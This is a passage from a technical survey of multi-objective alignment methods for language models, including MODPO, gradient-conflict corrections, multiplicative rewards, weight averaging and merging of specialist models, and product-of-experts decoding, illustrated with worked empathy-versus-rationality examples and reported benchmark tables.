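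Under the Bradley–Terry model, the sigmoid function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns the difference on the left into the probability that people find y⁺ more empathetic. MODPO replaces that difference with the right-hand side, applies −log σ, and minimises the result over the labelled pairs. The last term, with its weights, is the margin. Without the margin and with w_E = 1, the loss is ordinary DPO.

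In the exam example, comfort beats analysis on empathy by 0.8 and loses on rationality by 0.8. With equal weights the margin is −0.8, and subtracting it accounts for the whole empathy difference. Averaged over many raters, the loss is then lowest when the policy does not raise the probability of either reply relative to the other, whereas ordinary DPO would favour comfort. The mixed reply beats analysis on empathy by 0.5 and loses on rationality by 0.3. The margin therefore leaves 0.2 of the empathy difference unaccounted for, so with β at 0.1 the policy should make the mixed reply about 2.7 times as likely as the analysis. This matches the result of reinforcement learning on the weighted sum, which would give the mixed reply a probability of 58% and the analysis 21%.

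Zhou and colleagues report that MODPO matched or beat reinforcement learning on the weighted sum in safety training and in long answers to questions, using about a third of the computation. Developers train the reward model in the margin once and reuse it, but every new weighting needs another training run. The formula divides by w_E, so the attribute with the labelled pairs must have a nonzero weight. MODPO is trained toward the same optimum as the weighted sum, so it cannot favour the lowered mixed reply either.

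### When the gradients conflict

Suppose the model has only two parameters, the gradient of the empathy reward is g_E = (3, 0), and the gradient of the rationality reward is g_R = (−1, 1). Their inner product is 3 × (−1) + 0 × 1 = −3, which is negative, so the gradients conflict. Their sum is (2, 1), and its inner products with g_E and g_R are 6 and −1. A small step in the direction of the sum therefore makes replies more empathetic and less rational.

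PCGrad, a method from multi-task learning, removes from each gradient the part that opposes the other:

g_E′ = g_E − (g_E · g_R / ‖g_R‖²) g_R = (1.5, 1.5)

g_R′ = g_R − (g_E · g_R / ‖g_E‖²) g_E = (0, 1)

The new update is their sum, (1.5, 2.5). Its inner products with the original gradients are 4.5 and 1, so both rewards rise, although empathy rises more slowly than before. For two conflicting gradients, this method always raises both rewards, provided the step is small enough and the gradients are not exact opposites. If they are exact opposites, both projections are zero and the policy does not change.

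Fang and colleagues use this projection when two objectives matter equally. When one matters more, they keep its gradient unchanged and project only the other. If rationality matters more, the update is g_R + g_E′ = (0.5, 2.5), which raises rationality twice as fast as PCGrad's update does and empathy a third as fast.

PCGrad changes nothing when gradients don't conflict, even if one is much longer and dominates the sum. ORPG (objective-wise reconciled policy gradient) partly evens out their lengths. One setting takes the square root of each length, so lengths of 9 and 1 count as 3 and 1, and the adjustment is stronger when the gradients point in more similar directions. ORPG averaged 5.59 on helpfulness and 6.90 on harmlessness, well above GDPO. When Fang and colleagues tested the parts separately, most of the improvement came from this treatment of non-conflicting gradients, so at least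 in their setting, imbalance between the objectives hurt results more than conflict did.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives*, address a different weakness, which is that protecting every objective can override the user's weights. Their method, RACO, gives each objective its own DPO loss and adapts an earlier rule called conflict-averse gradient descent (CAGrad). Here g₁ and g₂ are gradients of losses, so training steps against them:

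1. Compute the weighted gradient g₀ = w₁g₁ + w₂g₂.
2. Find the mixture G_p = p₁g₁ + p₂g₂, with non-negative p₁ and p₂ adding up to one, that minimises G_p · g₀ + c‖g₀‖‖G_p‖. This identifies the correction that most helps the objective that would otherwise improve least. The number c, between 0 and 1, limits the size of the correction.
3. Lower p₁ to w₁ if it is larger, and p₂ to w₂ if it is larger. CAGrad does not have this step.
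4. Rescale the resulting mixture to length c‖g₀‖, add it to g₀, and take a step against the total.

Chen and colleagues illustrate the cap with two objectives, weighted 0.05 and 0.95, that disagree about every pair. CAGrad gives the objective with weight 0.05 a share of 0.69 in the correction, so the correction points partly against the weighted gradient. RACO cuts that share to 0.05.

| Update rule | Loss, weight 0.05 | Loss, weight 0.95 | Weighted loss |
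|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1.41 | 0.41 | 0.46 |
| Weighted sum, 1 step | 1.47 | 0.37 | 0.42 |
| CAGrad, 1 step | 1.39 | 0.39 | 0.44 |
| RACO, 1 step | 1.51 | 0.33 | 0.39 |
| Weighted sum, 100 steps | 2.87 | 0.06 | 0.20 |
| CAGrad, 100 steps | 1.77 | 0.19 | 0.27 |
| RACO, 100 steps | 2.19 | 0.12 | 0.22 |

Only CAGrad improves both objectives in the first step. RACO harms the minor objective more than the plain weighted sum does, because its capped correction points in almost the same direction as the weighted gradient and mostly lengthens the step. After 100 steps, RACO's result is between those of the other two methods. The cap thus keeps the update closer to the user's weights but protects the minor objective less.

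Chen and colleagues prove that any point RACO converges to is also a stationary point of the ordinary weighted loss, where no small change to the parameters would improve every objective at once. RACO therefore changes the path of training more than the kind of point it converges to. It can still produce a different model, because a large network has many such points and real training usually stops before reaching one. The proof assumes gradients computed on all the data, while the experiments used small batches.

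RACO had the best trade-offs between quality and conciseness in summaries on both Qwen3-4B and Llama3.1-8B. With a weight of 0.8 on quality, every method improved quality on the Llama model, but only RACO also improved conciseness. Quality and conciseness were measured by how strongly each model favoured the better summary and the shorter summary, respectively, in held-out pairs. In 60% of the dataset's pairs, the better summary was the longer one, so any gain on one measure was an equal loss on the other. A net gain across both measures can therefore come only from pairs in which the shorter summary was also better, and RACO seems to have learned more from these pairs than the other methods did.

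Tests on generated text also favoured RACO. Judge models' scores showed better trade-offs between quality and faithfulness in summaries, and between helpfulness and harmlessness in replies to risky prompts. GPT-5.1, instructed to put harmlessness first, favoured RACO less consistently and chose the baselines' replies in several comparisons. Chen and colleagues explain that with a high weight on harmlessness, RACO's replies were slightly less harmless but much more helpful.

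### When a high score hides a low one

A weighted sum lets a policy make up for failing on one attribute by doing well on another, and a policy usually learns the easier attribute first. In Liu and colleagues' mathematics runs, the small DeepSeek model earned nearly the full length reward within about 100 steps, while its correctness fell. Lowering the weight on length did little to prevent this kind of imbalance. On DeepSeek-R1-7B, cutting the weight from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 changed the share of overlong AIME answers by at most 1.3 percentage points, and only a weight of 0.25 clearly increased it.

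Making the easy reward depend on the hard one worked better. Liu and colleagues gave the length reward only to correct answers, with these results for DeepSeek-R1-7B on AIME:

| Training | Accuracy | Answers over the limit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.4% | 85.6% |
| GRPO, separate length reward | 50.2% | 2.1% |
| GDPO, separate length reward | 53.1% | 0.2% |
| GRPO, length reward only if correct | 53.3% | 29.2% |
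| GDPO, length reward only if correct | 57.7% | 12.3% |

With GDPO and the conditional reward, the model became more accurate than before training and still wrote far fewer long answers. A counselling reward could likewise count warmth only in replies that do not endorse the client's mistaken conclusion.

Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *FACES*, use a gradual version of this idea for emotional support based on both dialogue and images. They score each output from 0 to 1 on how well it reads the visual evidence, the person's emotion and their situation, on its choice of support strategy, and on the final reply. A system that understands the person well can still answer badly, so they average the three understanding scores and multiply by the other two:

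reward = (visual + emotion + situation)/3 × strategy × reply

Suppose one output scores 0.9 on each kind of understanding, 0.2 on strategy and 0.5 on the reply, and another scores 0.6 on everything. The first has the higher plain average of the five scores, 0.68 to 0.60, despite its poor strategy. Multiplying understanding, strategy and reply puts the second ahead, 0.22 to 0.09. With the product as the reward, no output can earn more than its strategy score or its reply score, however high its understanding scores are.

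In the exam example, the mixed reply with lowered scores has the highest product of empathy and rationality, about 0.20 compared with 0.09 for comfort and for analysis. No weighted sum could rank it first. With β at 0.1 and the even-handed reference model, a policy trained on the product would write the mixed reply 61% of the time, compared with 23% under the equal-weight sum. The product is calculated for each reply separately, so a policy cannot get a high product by alternating between comforting and analytical replies.

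Multiplying rewards also has drawbacks. When one factor is zero, improving the others doesn't raise the reward, so a policy that starts badly gets little guidance. Ren and colleagues therefore begin with a warm-up that rewards only the format and the final reply. They also average the understanding scores, because multiplying all five would make the reward too sensitive to noise. The product also depends on where each scale has its zero. Their judge model scores strategy from 1 to 5, and a score of 1 becomes 0 after rescaling, which makes the whole reward zero. To make a mistaken zero less likely, they score each output with three differently worded prompts.

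With replies limited to 15 words, FACES received an average score of 4.04 out of 5 from a judge model, compared with 3.61 for FIRES, the strongest earlier system, and people preferred FACES in 75.3% of comparisons. It is unclear how much the multiplication contributed to these gains, because FACES also introduced new reward measures and assigned credit to separate parts of the model's reasoning.

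### Offering many balances without retraining

Each set of weights needs its own joint training run, so varying the weights in steps of 0.1 takes 11 runs for two attributes, 66 for three and 286 for four. One way to avoid this is to give the policy the weights as input, as Gupta and colleagues do in the method they compared with averaged specialists.

Each training prompt begins with a randomly drawn set of weights, for example helpfulness 0.7 and harmlessness 0.3. The policy generates two replies, and reward models score both on every attribute without using the weights. The reply with the higher weighted sum is the preferred one in a DPO update. In the exam example, the comforting reply would beat the analytical one with a weight of 0.7 on empathy and lose with a weight of 0.3, so the policy has to use the weights to predict which reply will win. After training, a user can adjust the balance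 by changing the weights in the prompt.

How developers draw the weights affects which trade-offs the policy is trained on. Gupta and colleagues drew them evenly for dialogue, but got better results on summaries by drawing extreme weights more often. When they tested 11 weightings, the results were spread fairly evenly along the range of trade-offs. A similar policy trained with ordinary reinforcement learning responded less to the weights. Unlike averaging specialists for each request, this method needs only one set of parameters and no extra computation when the weights change. Choosing the weights is no easier, however, and developers cannot inspect the policy's behaviour at every setting.

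Kim and colleagues instead propose a small portfolio of policies that developers can examine one by one. Their algorithm, PALM, relies on the fact that a policy trained for one weighting is often nearly as good for similar ones. It lays out a grid of weightings and trains a policy for a grid point only if it cannot yet show that an existing policy is good enough there. It then removes redundant policies.

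The guarantee is that for every weighting w, some policy π in the portfolio satisfies

J_w(π) ≥ (1 − ε) · opt_w − δ

where J_w is the weighted objective, including the KL penalty, and opt_w is the best value that any policy can reach. Developers set two tolerances, μ and α. With d attributes, ε is at most 2μ, δ grows with both tolerances, and the portfolio contains at most

d · (2 + (6/μ) · log(1/α))^(d−1)

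policies. With μ at 0.1 and α at 0.01, each weighting gets at least 80% of its best value, minus δ. The limit is then 556 policies for two attributes and about 232,000 for three. These are worst cases, and Kim and colleagues report that PALM trained far fewer policies than its grid contained. Its portfolios also usually came closer to the best values than portfolios of the same size built from evenly spaced or random weights. The theorem assumes that training finds the best policy for each weighting, so any shortfall in training adds to the error.

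A policy with a near-optimal weighted score can still behave very differently from the optimal one. Suppose a provider can choose only among the three original exam replies, with no KL penalty. A portfolio of two policies, one that always gives the pure comfort reply and one that always gives the pure analysis reply, reaches at least 83% of the best score under every weighting. It therefore meets an 80% guarantee, but neither policy ever gives the student the mixed reply.

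## Averaging the weights of separately trained policies

A provider with one policy for comfort and another for analysis does not have to choose between them. If both started from the same base model, the provider can average their parameters to make a third policy, with no further training:

θ = λ_E θ_E + λ_R θ_R, where λ_E + λ_R = 1

Here θ_E and θ_R are all the parameters of the empathy and rationality specialists, respectively. Each parameter of the new model is the mean of the two corresponding parameters, weighted by λ_E and λ_R. Researchers often call the result a soup.

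Weight averaging is attractive mainly because it saves compute. Four attributes need only four training runs, whatever balances users later ask for, and a new attribute needs only one more. Different teams can train the specialists at the same time, and the averaged model is no larger or slower than one specialist. The method's usefulness then depends on the retained gain, which is the share of each specialist's improvement over the base model that the average keeps.

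### The first experiments

Rame and colleagues train one specialist per reward from a shared starting model, then average the specialists' weights. They try a range of averaging coefficients on validation prompts and keep the average that scores best on the user's own reward. They tested this on LLaMA-7B, which they had already trained to follow instructions. For summaries, one reward measured completeness and the other factual accuracy.

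The averaged policies were compared with policies trained jointly at many weightings. Each method was scored by the area between its Pareto front and an ideal point, so lower is better. On news articles, averaging scored 0.367 and joint training 0.340. On Reddit posts, averaging scored 1.176 and joint training 1.186, and in one image-captioning test both scored 0.140. Averaging therefore came close to matching joint training with only two training runs, while joint training needed one for each weighting.

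Some of these tests were easy, however, because the rewards were unlikely to conflict. For technical questions, film reviews and assistant replies, the reward models all scored whether an answer was adequate and differed mainly in design and training. Rame and colleagues also found that averaging did better relative to joint training when the rewards were more similar. In captioning, training on the METEOR metric lowered scores on the other metrics, and joint training beat averaging on a pair that included METEOR. They expect averaging to do worse when rewards are fully opposed.

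Jang, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Personalized Soups*, tested attributes that differ more. They defined three pairs of opposing preferences: replies suited to a schoolchild or a PhD student, concise or detailed replies, and friendly or unfriendly replies. They trained a specialist for each preference, starting from Tulu, a 7-billion-parameter model. Each simulated user wanted one preference from each pair, which gives eight combinations, and they averaged the weights of the three matching specialists. They mainly compared this with a single policy trained jointly on all eight combinations, with the desired preferences written in the prompt.

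GPT-4 and 24 crowdworkers compared replies to 50 prompts for each combination. The win rates below exclude ties, and the first two rows average over five opposing methods.

| Comparison | GPT-4 as judge | Human judges |
|---|---|---|
| Averaged specialists, mean win rate | 55.2% | 55.3% |
| Joint policy, mean win rate | 52.5% | 58.7% |
| Averaged specialists against joint policy | 53.0% | 43.8% |

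GPT-4's ratings slightly favoured the averaged specialists, while people preferred the joint policy. GPT-4 also labelled the preference data used for training, so its evaluation partly measures how well each policy learned to match GPT-4's labels. The human result is therefore better evidence about what users would like. Gupta and colleagues' comparison at equal training time also favoured the joint policy.

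Averaging was more clearly useful when Jang and colleagues added two new styles, sassy and sarcastic. Averaging required training only two more specialists, while the joint policy had to be retrained on all 16 combinations. GPT-4 preferred the averaged specialists in 59.1% of decided comparisons. However, the method never averaged specialists for two preferences from the same pair, so these experiments did not test combining specialists trained for directly opposite qualities.

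### Why averaging can work

It may seem odd that two one-sided policies could average to a balanced one. In the exam example with β at 0.1, each specialist writes the mixed reply only about 5% of the time. Suppose the model is as simple as possible, with one parameter for each reply, equal to the logarithm of its probability up to a constant. Training on empathy adds r_E/β to each parameter, and training on rationality adds r_R/β. The average of the two specialists has therefore gained

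(r_E + r_R)/(2β)

which is exactly what joint training on the equal-weight sum would have added. The averaged policy writes the mixed reply 58% of the time. The empathy specialist has made the analysis very unlikely and the rationality specialist has done the same to comfort, so the mixed reply is the only one that neither has pushed down so far.

In a real network, each parameter affects many replies and its effect depends on the other parameters, so the match is only approximate. Rame and colleagues show that averaging the parameters of two networks gives nearly the same result as averaging their outputs. The error grows with the square of the distance between the two sets of parameters. In their captioning test, averaging the outputs worked better but required running both networks.

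A shared base model helps to keep the specialists close together. Two networks trained separately from scratch may use different internal units for the same job, so averaging them can mix unrelated parameters. *TIES-Merging* (Yadav, Tam and colleagues, 2023) describes earlier experiments in which networks that shared part of their training could be averaged without losing accuracy, while averaging networks trained entirely separately caused a catastrophic drop.

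Researchers call the favourable case linear mode connectivity. Rame and colleagues define it for several rewards by requiring, for every reward R_k,

R_k(λ₁θ₁ + … + λₙθₙ) ≥ λ₁R_k(θ₁) + … + λₙR_k(θₙ)

The condition requires that if one specialist scores 0.9 on empathy and another scores 0.1, the model made by averaging their weights equally scores at least 0.5. This held in the paper's experiments, and the Pareto fronts stayed good when training for news summaries and captions ran twice as long. The paper gives no general proof that the condition will hold for a new pair of specialists.

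Connectivity rules out a collapse in reward between the specialists, but it does not guarantee that their average is the best possible compromise. To establish when it is, Rame and colleagues assume that each reward falls off quadratically around its specialist. The curvature measures how fast the reward falls as a parameter moves away from the specialist's value. If each reward has the same curvature in every direction, the best policy for any weighted sum of the rewards is some weighted average of the specialists. If the curvature is also equal across rewards, the right coefficients are the user's weights.

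### When the average is worse than the base model

Suppose the model has two parameters, x and y, and the base model is at (0, 0). The empathy specialist is at (1, 0) and the rationality specialist at (0, 1). The cost on each reward is how far it falls below its specialist's score:

empathy cost = (x − 1)² + c·y²

rationality cost = c·x² + (y − 1)²

The number c is the curvature of each reward along the parameter that the other specialist changed. When c is 1, both rewards have curvatures (1, 1). When c is 9, empathy has curvatures (1, 9) and rationality has (9, 1), so each reward is very sensitive to the other specialist's change.

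| Policy | Cost on each reward, c = 1 | Cost on each reward, c = 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Base model (0, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| Average (0.5, 0.5) | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| Joint optimum | 0.5, at (0.5, 0.5) | 0.9, at (0.1, 0.1) |

When c is 1, the average is the joint optimum and retains half of each specialist's gain. When c is 9, the average's empathy loss is 0.25 + 9 × 0.25 = 2.5, so the provider would have done better to keep the base model. No other coefficients that add up to one give a lower total loss. Joint training still improves on the base model, but its optimum retains only 10% of each specialist's gain. *Iterative Foundation Model Fine-Tuning on Multiple Rewards* (2025) warns more generally that when specialists differ widely, the merged policy may do badly on every objective.

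The specialists in this example are linearly connected. The empathy specialist has an empathy loss of 0 and the rationality specialist has one of 10, so connectivity only requires the policy with averaged weights to have an empathy loss of at most 5. A developer could confirm this and still end up with a policy worse than the base.

A better check is to score each specialist on the other's reward before averaging. If the reward is quadratic, moving halfway from one specialist to the other loses a quarter as much reward as moving all the way. This is why the average scores 2.5 below the empathy specialist on empathy when the rationality specialist scores 10 below it. The average therefore beats the base on empathy only if rationality training lowered the empathy reward by less than three times the amount empathy training raised it. Here rationality training lowered it by 9 and empathy training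 raised it by 1, so the average scores below the base. Real rewards are only roughly quadratic, so failing this check suggests that the average will score below the base but doesn't guarantee it.

Rame and colleagues also bound the loss from averaging, relative to the joint optimum. The bound depends on M, the largest ratio between the two rewards' curvatures along any parameter. If swapping specialists lowers each reward by the same amount, and the user weights the rewards equally, the loss is at most 3% of that amount when M is 2 and 16% when M is 9. In the example, 16% of 10 is 1.6, which is the gap between 2.5 and 0.9.

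They trace the loss to using the same coefficient for every parameter. If each parameter had its own coefficient, proportional to the curvature, x would be (1 × 1 + 9 × 0)/(1 + 9) = 0.1 and y would also be 0.1, which is the joint optimum. Fisher merging, an earlier method, is meant to do this by estimating how sensitive each specialist's output probabilities are to each parameter. Those sensitivities only approximate the curvatures of the rewards and are difficult to compute for billions of parameters.

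### Training the specialists on mixed rewards

Another solution is to make the specialists less extreme. In *Bone Soups*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025) train each model mainly on one reward but include some of the others. In the failure case, suppose one model is trained on 60% empathy and 40% rationality, and the other on the reverse. Their optima are at about (0.14, 0.07) and (0.07, 0.14). The average of the two models loses 0.90 on each reward, almost exactly as much as the joint optimum.

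Xie and colleagues give a quadratic example in which ordinary averaging reaches (2, 0) and the optimum is (2, −0.6). Averaging two models trained on 60/40 mixtures of the rewards reaches (2, −0.58). For real models, they use short trial runs to choose the mixture, because models trained on nearly equal mixtures would be too similar to give users much control. They report better trade-offs than ordinary averaging. However, every training run needs all the rewards, so one independent run is no longer enough to add a new attribute.

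*Which Objectives Need a Dial?* (2026) uses averaging in an even more limited way. It starts from policies trained jointly at several weightings and averages the two whose weightings are closest to the balance a user wants. This is still a heuristic, because the procedure never evaluates the objective at the user's own weighting.

### Trimming updates and agreeing on signs

Providers often receive specialists that are already trained, so they can only change how they merge them. The method of Yadav and colleagues, TIES, works with each specialist's update, which is its parameters minus the base model's. They identify two ways in which averaging damages updates. A change that matters to one specialist shrinks when averaged with tiny, unimportant changes from the others, and changes in opposite directions cancel. TIES has three steps:

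1. Keep only the largest changes in each update, for example the top 20%, and set the rest to zero.
2. For each parameter, add up the remaining changes and take the sign of the total.
3. Average only the changes that have this sign, ignoring zeros.

The developer then multiplies the merged update by a scaling factor and adds it to the base model. If three specialists change a parameter by 0.9, 0.5 and −0.2, plain averaging gives 0.4. TIES discards the negative change and averages the other two, which gives 0.7. When there are only two specialists and they change a parameter in opposite directions, TIES keeps the larger change and discards the other.

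Yadav and colleagues tested TIES on T5 models fine-tuned for separate language tasks and ViT models fine-tuned for separate vision tasks. The scores are averages over the tasks, and the Fisher and TIES results use validation data.

| Model | Separate specialists | Joint training | Plain average | Fisher merging | TIES |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5-Base | 82.8 | 83.6 | 65.9 | 68.9 | 73.9 |
| T5-Large | 88.8 | 88.1 | 59.6 | 64.6 | 76.9 |
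| ViT-B/32 | 90.5 | 88.9 | 65.8 | 68.3 | 73.6 |
| ViT-L/14 | 94.2 | 93.5 | 79.6 | 82.2 | 86.0 |

TIES beat plain averaging by 6 to 17 points, but joint training still beat TIES by 7 to 15 points. These models were trained on different tasks, so the table gives little evidence about merging two attributes that should appear in the same reply.

TIES also does not solve the failure case by itself. The two specialists change different parameters, so there are no opposing signs, and ignoring the zeros gives a merged update of (1, 1). With a scaling factor of 1, this update loses 9 on each reward, far more than the plain average does, but with a factor of 0.1 it reaches the joint optimum. The loss occurs because each reward is sensitive to a change that only the other specialist made. TIES does not measure that sensitivity, so the developer has to find the right factor by testing.

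### Decorrelating updates and freeing the coefficients

Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Value Alignment for LLMs via Value Decorrelation and Extrapolation*, change both the training and the merging. They train the specialists one after another with DPO. From the second specialist on, they add a penalty when its update is statistically related to the earlier ones:

loss = DPO loss + α · (sum of HSIC between this update and each earlier update)

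The Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC) measures dependence, including nonlinear dependence, between two sets of numbers. The number α sets the strength of the penalty.

Xu and colleagues let each merging coefficient range from 0 to 1 without requiring the coefficients to sum to 1. They test many combinations on validation data and keep those on the Pareto front. The two-parameter example shows why dropping the sum constraint can help. If c were 0, neither specialist would harm the other's reward, but averaging would halve both updates and leave each reward 0.25 below its specialist's score. Coefficients of (1, 1) would keep both gains. With c at 9, the best coefficients are (0.1, 0.1). Xu and colleagues favor the method because it allows larger updates, but the same search can also select smaller updates when those work better.

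They trained Llama-2-7B on Anthropic's data for helpfulness and harmlessness, and removed each part of the method in turn:

| Version | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | −0.43 | −0.33 |
| Neither change | −0.14 | 0.10 |
| Free coefficients only | 0.66 | 0.33 |
| Decorrelation only | 1.56 | 0.52 |
| Both | 1.66 | 0.61 |

Decorrelation accounts for most of the improvement. It also seems to do the specialists little harm, since each one did about as well on its own attribute as an ordinary DPO specialist. The full method had a better Pareto front than plain soups, the weighted DPO loss and MODPO, both here and on a second dataset about safety. These scores come from reward models, but GPT-4 also preferred the full method's replies to the baselines' on most attributes.

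Xu and colleagues cite the low cosine similarity between their updates as evidence of less interference. Low similarity can't be the whole explanation, because the updates in the failure case, (1, 0) and (0, 1), have a cosine similarity of zero and still average badly. Training in sequence also gives up some of the convenience of soups. Training each new specialist requires the earlier updates, so teams can't train them all in parallel, and a specialist obtained from someone else would not have been decorrelated.

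### Routing between low-rank adapters

All the methods so far produce one fixed set of parameters for each balance of objectives, so a prompt about a panic attack gets the same mixture of specialists as one about a tax form. *Multi-objective Large Language Model Alignment with Hierarchical Experts* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2025) lets the mixture vary with the text and across parts of the network.

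Their method stores each specialist as a low-rank adapter (LoRA). An adapter leaves a weight matrix W of the base model unchanged and adds a product BA, where B and A are thin matrices with far fewer numbers than W. Merging adapters requires some care. Averaging the B matrices and the A matrices separately does not give the average of the products. In the simplest case, with single numbers, one adapter might have B = A = 1 and another B = A = −1. Both products are 1, but the averaged B and A are both 0, so the update disappears. Li and colleagues avoid this by adding the adapters' outputs:

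output = Wx + ω₁(x)·B₁A₁x + … + ωₙ(x)·BₙAₙx

Here x is the network's internal representation of the text at that point, and the coefficients ω depend on it. The system has three levels:

1. Adapters come from existing specialists. Li and colleagues compress each specialist's update into an adapter, and also merge the updates to make extra adapters for intermediate balances, such as equal weights.
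2. Small routers, each a single linear layer in every module, compute the coefficients from x. Reinforcement learning trains each router for one balance while the adapters stay fixed, using the Tchebycheff rule so that the weakest attribute gets attention.
3. A fixed rule finds the routers and adapters whose balances are closest to the user's and combines them.

The method therefore needs some training, although much less than training a new policy. On HelpSteer, a dataset with five attributes, equal weights gave these reward scores:

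| Method | Helpfulness | Correctness | Coherence | Complexity | Verbosity | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewarded Soups | 67.2 | 68.0 | 76.8 | 37.3 | 41.9 | 58.2 |
| Hierarchical experts | 70.4 | 71.6 | 78.1 | 42.8 | 47.5 | 62.1 |

The routed adapters scored higher than the soup on every attribute. A policy trained to follow preferences stated in its prompt came closer to them, with a mean of 61.1. But the routed model responded less to the user's weights than the soup did. When the weights on complexity and verbosity were raised from 0.2 to 0.33, the soup's scores on them rose by 3.2 and 2.4 points, while the routed model's rose by only 0.4 and 1.8 but remained higher.

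The extra adapters contributed more than the routers. Li and colleagues started with two specialists. Adding one adapter for an intermediate balance greatly improved the front near that balance but not elsewhere, while adding one router alone helped only modestly. Adding both covered most of the front, and the router filled in balances that the adapter had missed. *Evolutionary Soups* (2026) also makes the coefficients depend on the text and the layer, but finds the routing rules by evolutionary search instead of gradient descent.

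Li and colleagues use joint training at each weighting as their upper bound, and the routed model approaches it without a full training run for every weighting. On helpfulness and harmlessness, which conflict strongly, the policy with preferences in its prompt was slightly better at some weightings. They suggest that this policy handles such conflicts better because it trains online, learning from its own new replies.

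## Combining specialists' next-token probabilities during generation

Averaging parameters fails when one specialist's changes damage what another has learned. A provider can avoid this by leaving the specialists unchanged, running them side by side and combining the probabilities they give to each possible next token. Combining probabilities takes more computation for every reply, but in theory it can reproduce the jointly trained policy exactly, without assuming anything about how the networks behave between two sets of parameters. EMORL, a method for counselling models, combines the specialists' hidden states instead.

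### Multiplying the specialists

Suppose that every specialist is optimal for its own reward, and that all of them share the same reference model and the same β. By the solution formula, specialist k's probability for a reply is then proportional to π_ref(y | x) · exp(r_k(x, y)/β). Now raise each specialist's probability to the power of its weight and multiply the results:

π₁(y | x)^w₁ · … · πₙ(y | x)^wₙ = π_ref(y | x)^(w₁ + … + wₙ) · exp((w₁r₁ + … + wₙrₙ)/β) / C(x)

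Here C(x) depends only on the prompt. If the weights add up to one, the right-hand side is the optimal policy for the weighted sum of the rewards, up to a constant. Dividing by the total over all possible replies removes the constant, so the normalised product of the specialists is that optimal policy.

The exam example confirms this. With β at 0.1 and a reference model that gives the three original replies equal probability, the policies are:

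| Policy | Comfort only | Analysis only | Acknowledge, then test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy specialist | 0.952 | 0.0003 | 0.047 |
| Rationality specialist | 0.0003 | 0.952 | 0.047 |
| Normalised product, equal weights | 0.212 | 0.212 | 0.576 |
| Specialist picked at random | 0.476 | 0.476 | 0.047 |

Before normalising, the product for comfort is the square root of 0.952 × 0.0003, or about 0.017, while the product for the mixed reply is 0.047. The mixed reply therefore becomes the most likely, at 58%, the same as under joint training. Picking a specialist at random averages the probabilities instead, so the mixed reply stays as rare as it was. A reply that one specialist favours and the other gives a very low probability is unlikely under the product but still likely under the average. *Ensembling Language Models with Sequential Monte Carlo* (Chan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared the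 two rules on a range of text-generation tasks and found that products consistently did better.

The weights do not have to add up to one. *PoEM* (2026) gives a general formula that raises the reference model's probability to the power of one minus the sum of the weights. With a weight of 1 on both attributes, a developer multiplies the two specialists' probabilities and divides by the reference model's. The mixed reply then gets 79%, the same as with weights of 0.5 each and half the β.

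A mismatch in β is a bigger problem. If the empathy specialist was trained with β at 0.1 and the rationality specialist with β at 0.5, equal weights in the product give empathy five times as much influence as rationality. The combined policy then gives comfort 71% of the time and analysis 3%, although the developer asked for an even balance.

Real specialists are never exactly optimal, so *PoEM* uses the reward each specialist implicitly maximises. The product is exactly optimal for the weighted sum of these implicit rewards, so any flaw in it comes from specialists that learned something other than the intended rewards.

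### Normalising at every token

Decoders cannot compute the total over all possible replies, so they multiply the specialists' next-token probabilities, normalise over the vocabulary, choose a token and repeat. This can give a very different policy from normalising over whole replies.

Suppose each exam reply is only two tokens long. The mixed reply starts with "Although". Comfort and analysis both start with "You", and the second token settles which of them it is. The decoder then works as follows:

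1. Both specialists give "You" a probability of 0.953 and "Although" 0.047, since each almost always writes its own one-sided reply. They agree, so multiplying with equal weights changes nothing.
2. After "You", the empathy specialist is almost certain to continue with comfort and the rationality specialist with analysis. The two products are equal, so each continuation gets a probability of 0.5.
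3. After "Although", there is only one possible continuation.

The result is 0.476 for comfort, 0.476 for analysis and 0.047 for the mixed reply. Picking a specialist at random would give the same probabilities, even though both specialists are exactly optimal. The decoder chooses "You" before the disagreement appears. At the second token, the two products add up to only 0.0366 because the specialists disagree strongly, but normalising scales the sum up to 1 and removes that information.

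*Metropolis-Hastings Dominates Importance Resampling for Policy Composition* (2026) gives the exact correction, which is to multiply a reply's probability under the token-by-token decoder by every total the decoder divided by while generating it. The result is proportional to the reply's true probability. It is 0.476 × 0.0366, or 0.017, for the comfort reply and 0.047 × 1, or 0.047, for the mixed reply. Normalising over all replies gives 0.212 and 0.576 again.

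Chan and colleagues found the same problem in a real model, GPT-2. They used the token-level product to generate 200 completions meant to suit both "My favorite physicist is" and "My favorite author is". They then scored each completion with the token-level product and with the product of its whole-string probabilities under the two prompts. The token-level product put too much probability on vague completions such as "a great guy" and too little on "Carl Sagan", because a word like "a" is a likely start after either prompt. They also scored the completions under the single prompt "My favorite physicist and author is". These scores had a correlation of 0.958 with the whole-string scores, but only 0.090 with the token-level scores.

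Their remedy, sequential Monte Carlo, extends many partial replies in parallel. Each has a weight that corrects for normalising at each step, and when the weights become too uneven, the algorithm copies replies with high weights and drops those with low ones. The result approaches the true product as the number of parallel replies grows, but the method can fail when there are few. If a developer samples ten replies from the two-token decoder, there is a 62% chance that none is the mixed reply, and reweighting cannot recover a reply missing from the sample. Chan and colleagues found that closer approximations to the true product can improve task performance, but every specialist has to process every parallel reply.

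### Multi-objective decoding

Shi, Chen and colleagues (2024) turned the product into a practical method, multi-objective decoding (MOD), in *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives*. At each step, every specialist computes its logits, the raw scores that a model converts into next-token probabilities. MOD adds the logits in proportion to the user's weights and picks the token with the highest total. It needs no reward model or further training, and users can change the weights with every request. The specialists can differ in size but must divide text into tokens the same way.

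Taking the best token at each step can run into the problem above. In the two-token example, MOD would start with "You" and give a one-sided reply. Shi and colleagues describe a more general version that keeps several partial replies and compares their products so far. With two partial replies, it would keep "Although" and end with the mixed reply, since 0.047 is greater than 0.017. But they kept only one partial reply in their tests of specialists trained with reinforcement learning. They acknowledge that decoding token by token may make the results worse.

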